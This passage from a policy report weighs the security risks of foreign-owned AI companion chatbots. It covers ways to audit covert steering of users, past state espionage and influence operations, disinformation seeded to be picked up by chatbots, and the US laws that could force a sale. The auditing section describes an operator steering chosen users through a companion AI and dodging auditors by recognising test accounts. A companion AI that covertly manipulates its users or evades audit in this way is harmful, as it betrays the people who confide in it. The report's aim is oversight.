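| Replies differ by country | Local law, or steering of one market |
| Only accounts that mention military jobs hear the argument | Deliberate targeting |

To find the cause of a change, the auditor needs the company's records. Comparing app-store versions won't help much, because the persona files and the model are on the company's servers and can change without an app update. A useful version log would list every change to the model, persona files, filters and scheduled messages, with the time and a digital fingerprint of each file. The auditor could then run a saved conversation through the old and new versions and compare the replies. Velez and colleagues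 did something similar when they replayed participants' earlier conversations under the persuasive instructions to predict how often basic income would come up. A dishonest company could leave entries out of its log, so the auditor should also check that the logged version produces replies like those the test accounts received.

Private chats are harder to audit than a public feed, because a message may exist only on one user's phone and the company's servers. If the operator steered 1 percent of users at random, 300 test accounts would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, but the chance would fall to 3 percent if it steered one user in 10,000. A real operation would choose its targets by what they had disclosed, so a test account posing as a soldier would need months of believable conversation to attract attention. The operator might also recognize test accounts by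 their new phones, data-center connections or repetitive questions, and leave them alone.

Using real users' conversations would avoid some of these problems, but few people with intimate histories would donate them. Software on volunteers' phones could instead search their chats for listed political subjects and send the auditor only the matching passages. That might uncover a campaign aimed at thousands of people, but an operator that steered a dozen officials would probably escape notice unless one of them complained or an inspector examined its servers.

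## Checking the record of state intelligence and influence operations

States have stolen intimate records on millions of people, recruited sources through fake online profiles and used human agents to seduce soldiers. They have also used chatbots to write propaganda, usually for small audiences. No public case appears to combine these methods in a companion app. Reading one target's chats would be close to what states already do, but having an AI character cultivate thousands of people would go much further.

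### Theft of personal records

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had copied its background-check files. The files covered 21.5 million people, 19.7 million of whom had applied for a background check. Most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. The application forms ask about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and some mental health treatment, because the government wants to know what a foreign intelligence service could use against an employee. US officials blamed China, which denied responsibility.

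The best-known consequence was that the CIA withdrew some officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution, according to the Washington Post. China could have compared the embassy's staff with the stolen files and suspected any supposed diplomat who was missing from them. No public prosecution has shown that China used the files to blackmail anyone.

US prosecutors also charged four Chinese military officers over the 2017 theft of about 145 million Americans' records from the credit bureau Equifax. China's interest in bulk personal data is therefore well established. These thefts reduce what a companion app's database would add, but the personnel files are now 11 years old. A 28-year-old sergeant was still in school when the hackers took them, and young service members are among the more likely companion users.

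At least one group of state hackers also collects private conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that linked victims' WhatsApp accounts to browsers it controlled. The hackers suppressed read receipts so victims would not notice, then bulk-exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Their targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

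### Help from inside the company

In two American cases, prosecutors alleged that governments had reached users through a technology company's staff. In December 2020, prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, a China-based employee of the American video-call company Zoom, with helping the Chinese authorities disrupt online meetings about the Tiananmen Square killings. Zoom acknowledged that an employee had given those authorities some user data, including data on fewer than ten users outside China. Jin has not stood trial.

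In the other case, Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees. One looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of government critics, and fled before he could be arrested. A US jury convicted the other in 2022.

Neither government owned the company it exploited, so a change of owner would not have prevented either case. China relied on an employee within its reach, and Saudi Arabia on employees it could recruit. Both targeted particular critics. These cases are the closest precedents for the intelligence risk from companion apps, because a Talkie employee could look up a dissident's account just as a Twitter employee could.

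### Recruitment through fake profiles

In October 2023, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online, up from MI5's estimate of 10,000 two years earlier. On June 3, 2026, the security services of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning about the practice, according to MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026). The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that China's military intelligence services had placed thousands of job advertisements.

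The bulletin, which appears in full in the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, describes the approach. An intelligence officer or an associate poses as a recruiter for a consulting firm outside China and advertises for a defense or foreign policy analyst. The recruiter ranks applicants by their likely access to secrets, interviews some of them by video and asks for a trial report on a harmless subject. The recruiter later asks for more privileged information and moves the conversation to an encrypted app. Recruits earn from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report. Some have faced prosecution or lost their jobs or clearances, but the bulletin does not give the number.

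Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as a Chinese agent in the United States, advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm and received more than 400 résumés. About 90 percent came from American military and government personnel with security clearances. According to court documents, two of the people who wrote reports for him had told him they were short of money. A companion chatbot's records could help a recruiter find such people, but Yeo found them with a job advertisement and a networking site.

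Recruiters have begun to use AI for this work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy to American state officials and policy analysts. One user uploaded screenshots of a target's LinkedIn profile so the model could personalize the message. Another asked how to install software that swaps faces on live video. OpenAI could not tell whether the users sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone replied.

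### Romantic approaches by human agents

Intelligence services used romance long before dating apps. East Germany's "Romeo" spies, for example, courted women with access to secrets. Russia now uses it to lure Ukrainian soldiers to their deaths. Ukraine's security service, the SSU (2026), says it has prevented more than 50 such attempts on dating sites and in chat rooms since January. That month, a soldier went to meet a date in Zaporizhzhia and a man stabbed him six times. The SSU identified a woman who had written to the soldier from a fake account on Russian orders.

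Other Russian approaches aim to recruit people. A woman working for Russia's FSB met a 23-year-old man from Pokrovsk on a dating site and later had him scout Ukrainian troop positions, until the SSU detained him. In another scheme, fake female accounts get personal details and contacts from Ukrainian men. According to the SSU, a Russian handler then poses as a Ukrainian security officer and uses the chats to accuse the man of working for Russia. An intelligence service could use a companion chatbot's stored conversations in the same way, and the chatbot would write the messages for it.

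Conversation alone can be enough to get secrets. David Slater, a civilian employee of the US Air Force, pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to disclose classified information about the war in Ukraine. He had passed it to someone who claimed to be a Ukrainian woman on a dating site, and US authorities have not publicly said who that person was. *Inside Russian-Ukrainian Tinder espionage* (Lastovyria, 2026) describes a Russian military engineer who told an admiring online contact about the anti-drone turrets he designed.

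Indian police arrested an air force wing commander on May 31, 2026, for allegedly sending documents to a woman online. *The virtual Juliet* (2026) attributes the approach to Pakistani intelligence, but the officer was still awaiting trial two months later.

Intelligence operations have also used purpose-built apps. In February 2020, the Israeli military announced that Hamas, which then governed Gaza, had used fake profiles of young women to persuade soldiers to install spyware disguised as photo-sharing and chat apps. The military counted a few hundred affected phones and reported no significant loss of information.

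### Influence operations that use AI

State propagandists have used AI mainly to produce more text and manage fake accounts. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) probably came from China, though some of them involved hacking or social engineering.

The table gives the measured reach of six operations. The first comes from Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), the next two from OpenAI's February 2026 report, and the last three from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

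| Operation | Who ran it | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts for hire | A commercial operator | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts |
| "No Bell", about African politics | Probably Russian | About 3,000 followers on one page and almost none on three others, but African news sites ran its articles |
| "Fish Food", posts for the Rybar network | Probably Russian | Tens of thousands of views for some posts, almost none for others |
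| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Staff and contractors of those outlets | About 2,000 views for one matched post, and some text went on air |
| "Cognitive warfare" campaigns | Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Sympathetic channels shared some content, with no audience count |
| Election platform for Malaysia | A company in Istanbul | About 1,000 fake accounts, with no sign that real communities picked up the posts |

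China's effort is the largest described in the two companies' reports. One ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement edited status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI inferred from them that the program employed at least hundreds of people and ran thousands of fake accounts. The user described tactics ranging from mass posting to forging documents and impersonating US officials. These figures don't measure how many people the program reached or persuaded.

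OpenAI attributed the uneven results partly to the popularity of the accounts that posted the material. Posts from the same AI-generated batch could do well or go largely unnoticed. The weak record of AI propaganda is therefore limited evidence about companion apps. Most of these operators had plenty of text but no audience. A companion app's owner already has one, though the eight-week covert experiment suggests that having an audience is not enough to persuade people.

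One recent Chinese tactic more closely resembles the use of a companion chatbot. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that were probably Chinese. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), users invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage a YouTuber whose videos criticized the United States. They apparently aimed to influence one person by being supportive, though they did so on ordinary social media rather than through a companion chatbot.

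### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company, may have planned more personalized influence operations. Goldstein and Benson, researchers at Vanderbilt University, obtained nearly 400 pages of its internal documents, which the university is releasing in stages (Vanderbilt University, 2025). The documents describe a system that profiles people from their social media activity and generates messages tailored to them. They also refer to profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress.

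According to The Record, Benson was at first very skeptical of the files. He then found that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had founded GoLaxy, and that the company claimed ties to military and civilian intelligence. Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, but that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) places GoLaxy among several for-profit firms that do such work for the Chinese Communist Party.

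In a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025), the two researchers argue that GoLaxy is already conducting a subtle new kind of AI propaganda. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but a company's own documents tend to overstate what its products can do, and no one has independently measured how many people its messages reached or persuaded. A profile of a member of Congress also doesn't show that anyone sent that member a message. GoLaxy denied the allegations.

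### Russia's Pravda network and chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people read them. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, found that the English-language site averaged about 1,000 visitors a month. But the network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, which led some researchers to suspect that the articles were meant for AI systems.

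In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten major chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim neutrally, with a leading question, and while posing as someone trying to spread it, for a total of 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33 percent of the answers, and 56 answers linked to Pravda articles.

Five months later, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a much smaller effect in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Five percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent cited Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. Most of these citations came in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers found little sign of successful manipulation and concluded that the chatbots were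 filling gaps in the available information.

The two rates are not directly comparable because the tests used different questions and chatbots. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and wrote a third of its prompts as if they came from a propagandist. The later study was small, but it probably better reflects what an ordinary user would see. Neither study measured whether anyone believed the answers. A companion app that searches the web could pick up the same claims whoever owned it, so these findings are a weak argument for restricting foreign ownership.

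### Whether TikTok's feed favored China

TikTok is the closest comparison for influence through a Chinese-owned app. In December 2023, the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American research group that works with Rutgers University, compared post counts for the same hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. Instagram had roughly two posts for each one on TikTok for pop culture and American politics. The ratio was more than 50 to one for Tiananmen Square and more than 150 to one for the Hong Kong protests.

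Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, pointed out a serious flaw in comparing Instagram with TikTok. Instagram launched in 2010 and had years to accumulate posts before most Americans had heard of TikTok. A subject discussed heavily in 2014 would therefore look suppressed on TikTok even if nobody had manipulated the feed. The two apps' users also differ in age and interests.

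The institute's next study avoided the problem of age. Its researchers opened 24 new accounts across TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, searched for terms such as "Tibet" and "Uyghur", and classified the videos that came up. On TikTok, users liked and commented on videos critical of the Chinese Communist Party nearly four times as much as favorable ones, but searches returned nearly three times as many favorable videos as critical ones. Instagram and YouTube had no such mismatch. In a separate survey of 1,214 Americans, heavier TikTok users had a better opinion of China's human rights record.

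This is stronger evidence that TikTok's results were unusual, but it does not establish why. Chinese state media and travel promoters may upload more videos there, and critics of Beijing may avoid a Chinese app. New accounts that search for "Tibet" also differ from ordinary users, who mostly watch what the feed shows them. TikTok called the experiment flawed and said the experiment's design guaranteed the result. The survey has another weakness, because people who already think well of China may be more willing to use TikTok.

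In a larger audit, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 experiments with test accounts during the 2024 US presidential campaign and found that TikTok's recommendations leaned toward Republican content. They could not determine the cause from outside. An algorithm that rewards engagement could produce such a lean without anyone intending it, so a skewed feed does not prove that a state was involved.

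The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) asked how outsiders would know if the Chinese state were using TikTok in this way. DFRLab's *TikTok* found no evidence of systematic use in early 2024, but also little to prevent it. US law did not require platforms to disclose how their algorithms worked or what they removed. The government's lawyers later defended the forced sale of TikTok without public proof that China had manipulated the American feed. Such use would be even harder to detect in companion chats because they are private.

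### The search for a companion case

There appears to be no public case of a state using a companion chatbot to collect intelligence or influence its users, or of an intelligence service using an AI to carry on a romance with a target. This is based on general news searches, not a complete review of court records and foreign-language reporting, so a lesser-known case may exist.

The closest state case is Russia's campaign against Ukrainian soldiers. In *Fast kill but also long game*, Mukhina (2026) reports that Russia is using AI-generated women and long conversations to lure the soldiers to their deaths. The SSU spokesman's remarks in InternetUA's *Схеми «медових пасток» росіяни можуть реалізовувати і довгостроково* (2026) support a narrower claim. He described three versions of the scheme: one uses AI-generated pictures that are hard to tell from photographs of real women, one uses real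 women in Russian-occupied territory, and one uses women in territory that Ukraine controls.

The spokesman also said that some exchanges had lasted for months and that the Russians had killed their target in six cases. He did not say that a chatbot had written any of the messages or that AI had played a part in the deaths.

Criminals and commercial operators have gone further with automation. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, whose chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Human workers using ChatGPT then took over and pressed the men for money. The scammers' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

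Anthropic also uncovered a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users. According to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), three in four profiles were AI, and the studio hired real people mainly for video calls. Nothing public connects the studio to the Chinese government. But the studio had most of what an intelligence service would need to automate romantic approaches, including control of the app, American users and AI characters that people took for human. An intelligence service could copy the method or hire someone who already used it.

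### Two tempting inferences

Some critics of restriction treat the lack of a public case as evidence that the risk is low. That evidence is stronger for operations that would be likely to become public. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20 percent chance that a state has secretly read companion conversations, and thinks such an operation would have had only a 10 percent chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no case should lower the estimate to about 18 percent. If the assessor starts with the same 20 percent for a campaign to steer millions of users, but thinks it would have had an 80 percent chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall to about 5 percent.

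These inputs are invented, but secretly reading chats is probably much harder to notice than steering many users at once. The Saudi lookups at Twitter took place in 2015, and charges followed four years later, in 2019. Most companion apps are less than four years old. In the Dragos test, three hosting companies did not know that attackers were copying their customers' prompts until an outsider told them.

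Capability and motive alone do not prove high risk, though advocates of restriction sometimes treat them as proof. China probably could get Talkie's conversations, and it has collected intimate data before. But the same is true of many Chinese phones, games and shopping apps, and of American companies with engineers in China, so an assessor needs other evidence to decide which ones to restrict.

Intelligence services also have alternatives to companion chatbots. A fake recruiter profile costs little, and a service can abandon it once somebody exposes it. If investigators caught MiniMax passing users' conversations to the Chinese government, the company could lose most of its foreign business. DFRLab found that Chinese influence campaigns had used Facebook and X far more than TikTok, which suggests that Beijing often achieves its aims through platforms it does not control.

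So the assessor should ask what a companion app would give a state that a job advertisement or a fake dating profile would not. Much as with data brokers, the app would offer little help in finding targets, but more in working out how to approach someone the intelligence service has already chosen.

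## Deciding whether investment screening or a forced sale applies

An official who judges a companion app to be a security risk still needs a law that applies to it. CFIUS can act only when a foreigner buys into an American business. It could stop a Chinese company from buying Replika, but it probably has no authority over Talkie, which a Chinese company built. PAFACA can force a sale without such a purchase, but only if the owner runs an app where users can see what other users have made. The Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology don't require a purchase or an app of that kind, but in 2020 courts blocked a ban on TikTok that relied on the same underlying statute.

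### What CFIUS can review

The Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) contains the detailed rules. The Treasury amends them from time to time, so an official should check the current text. A deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business is a covered transaction, whatever the business does. A smaller investment is covered only if it brings certain rights, such as a board seat or a say in important decisions, and the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

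Suppose a Shanghai company wanted to invest in Replika. If it bought the whole company, CFIUS could review the deal even if Replika stored no sensitive data. If it bought 4 percent of the shares and the right to observe board meetings, CFIUS would probably have to show that Replika held sensitive personal data. If it bought 4 percent and got no special rights, CFIUS could not review the deal.

Whether a foreign investor may keep a minority stake can remain undecided for years. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026) cites March 2026 reports that the Trump administration was deciding whether the Chinese company Tencent could keep its holdings in several gaming companies, including Epic Games, the owner of Fortnite.

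Most buyers of a companion company would not have to notify CFIUS. For businesses that hold sensitive data, the duty to file applies when a single foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the buyer and the buyer takes at least 25 percent of the business. The known state-linked stake in MiniMax is far below 49 percent, so MiniMax could buy an American companion company without triggering this duty, though a separate duty covers some businesses with critical technology. Officials therefore have to look for unreported deals. They can still act after a deal closes, because CFIUS can undo purchases it never cleared, as Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Forces Kunlun to Unwind 2016 Acquisition of Grindr* (2019) points out.

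### Whether companion chats count as sensitive personal data

The definition of sensitive personal data is in section 800.241 of the rules. Apart from genetic test results, which have their own clause, the data must identify people and fall into one of ten categories. The business must also meet one of these conditions:

- It has held such data on more than one million people at some point in the previous 12 months.
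- It has a demonstrated business objective of passing one million, and the data is an integrated part of its main product.
- It targets or tailors its product to the staff or contractors of military or national security agencies.

Foreign users count toward the million, because the Treasury decided that most companies can't confirm their users' citizenship. A company can also qualify before it reaches a million users. The rules give the example of a mapping start-up that has far fewer subscribers but has told potential investors it will pass a million within two years. A companion start-up that told investors the same thing would presumably qualify too. A companion marketed to soldiers with a discount only for uniformed personnel would qualify at any size.

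One of the ten categories covers private messages, but almost certainly not chats with a bot. It applies to messages "between or among users", and only if a primary purpose of the product is to let users communicate with one another. A companion character is not a user, and most people open the app to talk to the character. An app built around group chats, where several people talk to each other and to a character, might be an exception.

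Other categories fill much of the gap.

| What the app holds | Category that could apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been depressed since the divorce" | Physical, mental or psychological health | Covered |
| Missed mortgage payments | Financial data that could reveal hardship | Probably covered |
| The phone's location | Geolocation | Covered if the app collects it |
| Recordings of voice calls | Biometric templates | Covered only if the app makes a voiceprint |
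| A remark that the user has a security clearance | Clearance status | Probably covered |
| An affair, or a grudge against a boss | None | Not covered |

The health category is the most useful for companion chatbots. A user's own account of feeling depressed fits its plain wording, which doesn't require a diagnosis or a doctor. A buyer's lawyers could argue that a passing remark in a chat is not health data, and the rules include no example that settles the question.

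The one-million threshold counts only people whose data falls into the categories, not everyone with an account. An American companion chatbot with five million users would exceed it on health data alone if more than one in five of them had mentioned a health condition. The total combines different people across categories, so 700,000 people with health data and 400,000 others with location data would be enough.

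The last row of the table shows a weakness, because affairs and grudges are among the facts most useful to an intelligence recruiter. But none of this affects a purchase of control, so the weakness matters only for minority investments.

### The forced sale of Grindr

Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people, is the closest precedent for the forced sale of an app that holds intimate conversations. Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese gaming company, bought a majority of the California business in 2016 for $93 million, according to press reports cited by Marketing Dive. CFIUS had not cleared that purchase. Kunlun acquired the rest in January 2018, bringing the total price to about $243 million, according to WEHO Online's *With the Deal Approved, Grindr Now Is Back in U.S. Ownership* (2020).

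Kunlun, Grindr's Chinese owner, gave some of its engineers access to user information, according to Reuters reporting described in RADII's *Chinese Company Sells Grindr for $608 Million Following US Security Concerns*. In March 2019, Reuters reported that CFIUS had told Kunlun its ownership of Grindr was a national security risk. Two months later, Kunlun agreed to sell the app by June 2020. Morris (2019) reports that the agreement also barred Kunlun from accessing members' information.

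In March 2020, Kunlun told the Shenzhen stock exchange that it would sell its 99 percent stake in Grindr to a group called San Vicente Acquisition for about $608.5 million, according to Caixin Global's *Grindr's China Owner Sells Gay App for $600 Million* (2020). CFIUS approved the sale that May.

CFIUS never published its reasons for ordering the Chinese company Kunlun to sell Grindr. South China Morning Post's *China's Kunlun says US approves sale of Grindr to investor group* attributes the order to concerns about the safety of data such as private messages and users' HIV status. Companion chatbots hold similar data, so the case suggests that CFIUS would act if a Chinese company bought a large American one. But nobody outside the government can tell which facts were decisive, or whether CFIUS had evidence that Chinese officials had seen the data.

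Kunlun sold Grindr more than four years after its first purchase, and the sale could not retrieve any data that someone had already copied. Kunlun still received about two and a half times what it had paid. Having more than a year to find a buyer helped, as did Grindr's move from a loss in 2018 to a $23 million profit in the first nine months of 2019.

A few days after the approval, the South China Morning Post reported Reuters' finding that the buyers had financial and personal links to Kunlun. This shows that an official who approves a sale should trace the buyer's money and contracts as carefully as the original owner's, though such links do not prove that Kunlun kept any influence.

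In the same period, CFIUS forced the Chinese company iCarbonX to give up PatientsLikeMe, a service where people described their illnesses and met others who shared them. *TikTok Facing CFIUS Scrutiny* (Houck, 2019) links that decision to the sensitivity of the medical information. If that link is right, health details that people volunteer can be enough for CFIUS to force a sale, even without hospital records.

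Kunlun is now reportedly the parent of Linky, one of the larger companion apps. CFIUS was able to make Kunlun sell Grindr because Kunlun had bought an American company. If Kunlun's Singapore subsidiary built Linky itself, as it appears to have done, CFIUS has no purchase to undo, even though Linky's conversations may be just as private as Grindr's.

### Musical.ly and the limit of screening

CFIUS could review TikTok because of an acquisition. In November 2017, ByteDance paid roughly $1 billion for Musical.ly, a short-video app that was founded in Shanghai and had an office in California, and later merged it into TikTok. The Congressional Research Service puts Musical.ly's American audience at 80 million monthly users, but Houck, citing the company, gives only 26.5 million for TikTok two years later. The larger figure may count registered accounts rather than active users.

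CFIUS began reviewing ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly about two years after the deal. The divestment order of August 2020 covered much more than Musical.ly. It required ByteDance to give up any property used to support TikTok in the United States, along with data obtained from American users. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so the two sides could negotiate. No court has decided whether the purchase of one app lets the president order the sale of a much larger business that grew out of it.

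An official should therefore check whether a companion's owner has ever bought an American company, even a small one. Under the Treasury's rules, a foreigner who buys only a company's software has not acquired an American business, but one who also buys its customer lists, trademarks and domain names has. Nothing reported about Talkie's origins points to such a purchase.

A company that builds an app abroad and offers it through an app store does not acquire an American business by doing so, however many Americans use the app. In an example from the rules, a foreign company provides remote services to American customers but has no office, staff or assets in the United States. It is not an American business, so CFIUS would have no power over even a change in its ownership. If the company opened a new American subsidiary, that would not be a covered transaction either, because the company would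 be starting a business rather than acquiring one.

Supply contracts also fall outside, so CFIUS could not review a Californian companion company's deal to get its replies from MiniMax.

### Applying PAFACA's tests

PAFACA, which appears as a note in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, can apply to an app even if no foreign company has acquired a U.S. business. The law names TikTok and other ByteDance apps. It covers any other app only if the operator meets the law's tests for foreign control and type of service, and the president then finds a significant threat to national security.

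A company meets the control test in any of three ways:

- It has its headquarters, principal place of business or legal registration in a foreign adversary country.
- People or companies from such countries together own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly.
- Someone from such a country directs or controls it.

MiniMax is a Cayman company, but it meets the control test because it runs its business from Shanghai. Its Singapore subsidiary, SUBSUP, meets the test because MiniMax owns it. The Romanian couple who run AICHIKI would not meet it, because Romania is not a foreign adversary. The 20 percent test can also cover companies that most people would call American. If two unrelated Chinese funds each held 10 percent of a Californian start-up, the start-up would meet the control test even though its founders could outvote both funds.

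The remaining tests concern the service. The table applies them to two invented Chinese-owned companions.

| Test | Users publish characters for others | Private chats with the company's own characters |
|---|---|---|
| More than one million monthly active users in two of the last three months | Depends on size | Depends on size |
| Users have accounts to generate, share and view content | Met | Doubtful, because they share nothing |
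| Users can generate or distribute content that others can view | Probably met | Not met |
| Users can view content that others made | Probably met | Not met |

Talkie resembles the first app because its users can create and publish characters. A character's name, picture and backstory are text and images that one user made and others can see. The character's replies are harder to classify because a model writes them, but the law requires only that some content pass between users.

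The second app would fall outside the law, however sensitive its conversations. Congress designed the tests around social media, where influence spreads from user to user, unlike in private companionship. An owner could also try to avoid the law by removing public characters before the president acts, since only the user-count test covers previous months.

The law may still reach an app that offers only private chats if the same company also operates a qualifying app. Operating a qualifying app makes a company covered, and the president can then designate apps that the covered company operates. On a literal reading, if Talkie makes MiniMax a covered company, the president could also designate a MiniMax app that offers only private chats. No court appears to have tested this reading. A companion app run by ByteDance would be a simpler case, because the law names ByteDance and covers its apps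 without applying a content test.

The user threshold is ambiguous too. PAFACA refers to users "within the land or maritime borders of the United States" in setting penalties, but not in setting the one-million threshold, which suggests that worldwide users count. Talkie would meet the threshold either way if the earlier assumption of 2 million American adults is about right. Whether a companion with 3 million users worldwide and 300,000 in the United States met it would depend on how a court read the law.

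### How a designation would work

The president must publish a notice of the proposed designation and send Congress a public report, with a classified annex, at least 30 days before making the designation. The report must describe the specific security concern and list the assets the owner would have to sell. In July 2024, President Biden delegated these powers to the attorney general, in consultation with other departments. The ban takes effect 270 days after the designation, so at least 300 days would pass between the report and the ban. The president can add up to 90 days if a sale is well under way.

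The ban prohibits app stores and hosting companies from distributing or hosting the app in the United States. Each company could owe up to $5,000 for every American user who gets access through its violation, or up to $10 billion for 2 million users. The law does not punish users, and it entitles them to request a copy of their account data before the ban begins. Users of a companion chatbot might want that copy more than users of most other apps.

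A sale lifts the ban only if the president determines that it ends the adversary's control and rules out any operational relationship with the former owner, including data sharing. A buyer of Talkie therefore could not keep sending conversations to MiniMax's models. It might be able to send them to an unrelated Chinese supplier, because the condition covers only companies formerly affiliated with the app. Much depends on how strictly the president applies the condition. In the TikTok joint venture that President Trump approved, ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit, and still owns the algorithm that the venture licenses.

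### What the TikTok ruling would support

The owner of a designated companion chatbot would probably argue that the order violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government could make a good reply based on *TikTok v. Garland*, but the ruling is narrower than its outcome suggests.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law aimed at what people say, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. They apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that restricts speech but has some other aim. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

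The D.C. Circuit (2024), the appeals court that heard the case first, assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law on two grounds, data collection and covert manipulation of content. The U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and relied on data collection alone. Keeping Americans' personal data from China is unrelated to the content of any video, so that aim did not trigger strict scrutiny. Because the Court found that Congress would have passed the law to protect data alone, it did not have to decide whether fear of manipulation could justify a forced sale.

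There was much less evidence of manipulation. The government acknowledged to the D.C. Circuit that it had no specific intelligence that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States. But it argued that ByteDance had censored content elsewhere at China's request and would try to comply if asked to do so in America. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as an informed judgment. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the Supreme Court's result, was less receptive, writing that what one person calls "covert content manipulation" another may call "editorial discretion".

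An official preparing a case against a companion chatbot should therefore base it on the conversations the app stores. A claim that the app's characters favor Beijing's view of Taiwan would be harder to prove and could lead a court to apply strict scrutiny. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to rule that Character.AI's output was speech. Even if the replies are not speech, users could claim a right to receive them or to publish their own characters.

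The data argument would apply only partly to a companion chatbot. The Supreme Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its TikTok holding and wrote that a law aimed at anyone else would need a separate inquiry. It cited TikTok's scale of more than 170 million American users. Talkie may have about 2 million, although what they tell it is often more intimate than a viewing history.

The public record against TikTok was also unusually full. It included more than two years of negotiations, former employees' accounts of data being sent to China, and a Communist Party committee of at least 138 employees at ByteDance's Beijing office. For Talkie, the public record so far consists mainly of its Chinese ownership, an old privacy review, and the Dragos findings about MiniMax's other customers. The Court relied only on public evidence, so an official can't assume that a classified annex would make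 up for a thin public report.

A companion app's owner could also argue that PAFACA is content-based because its general process exempts apps whose main purpose is to let users post product, business or travel reviews. TikTok argued that this exemption favors some subjects over others, but the Court did not decide the question because the exemption does not apply to the part of the law that names TikTok. The general process covers every other app, so the first owner designated under it could ask the courts to decide.

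### The Commerce Department's powers

The Commerce Department can act against a foreign app even if there has been no acquisition and the app hosts no user-made content. A 2019 executive order declared a national emergency over foreign threats to information technology, and presidents have renewed the emergency every year. If the department finds an undue or unacceptable risk, its rules let it ban or set conditions on the sale or use of technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has legal power over.

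A second order, issued in 2021, covers internet-connected apps and directs the department to consider the sensitivity of the data an app collects, the number and sensitivity of its users, and whether outsiders can reliably audit it. A Chinese-owned companion chatbot would do badly on all three criteria if it had many military users and nobody independent could inspect its servers.

In June 2024, the Commerce Department used its powers to ban antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. It reasoned that Russia could give Kaspersky orders, that the software had deep access to customers' computers, and that the company could install malicious code through updates or withhold updates. Kaspersky had to stop selling to new American customers within a month and stop updating existing customers' software after about three months. Action under PAFACA, by comparison, would take at least 300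 days.

Like the antivirus maker, the owner of a Chinese companion chatbot is within an adversary's legal reach and can change its service remotely. But a phone app usually has much less access to a device than antivirus software does, so the case would have to rest on the conversations themselves.

The emergency order's main legal weakness is that it relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which does not let the president regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020, federal courts blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok because the restrictions exceeded the president's powers under IEEPA. The Kaspersky ban did not raise the same problem because the company's software scanned for viruses. A companion chatbot sends its users text, pictures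 and stories, which look much more like informational materials, but it is unclear whether they qualify when a machine composes them for one person.

The department could reduce that risk by regulating how the app handles data instead of banning it. For example, it could bar staff in China from opening Americans' conversations. Its powers also seem the best fit for an American companion chatbot that sends users' messages to a Chinese inference provider, because they cover the use of foreign technology as well as its ownership.

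Two other data laws do not provide for a forced sale. The 2024 ban on selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries applies only to data brokers, not to companies that collect data directly from their own users. The Department of Justice rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts certain data transactions with China and other countries.

### A review modeled on Team Telecom

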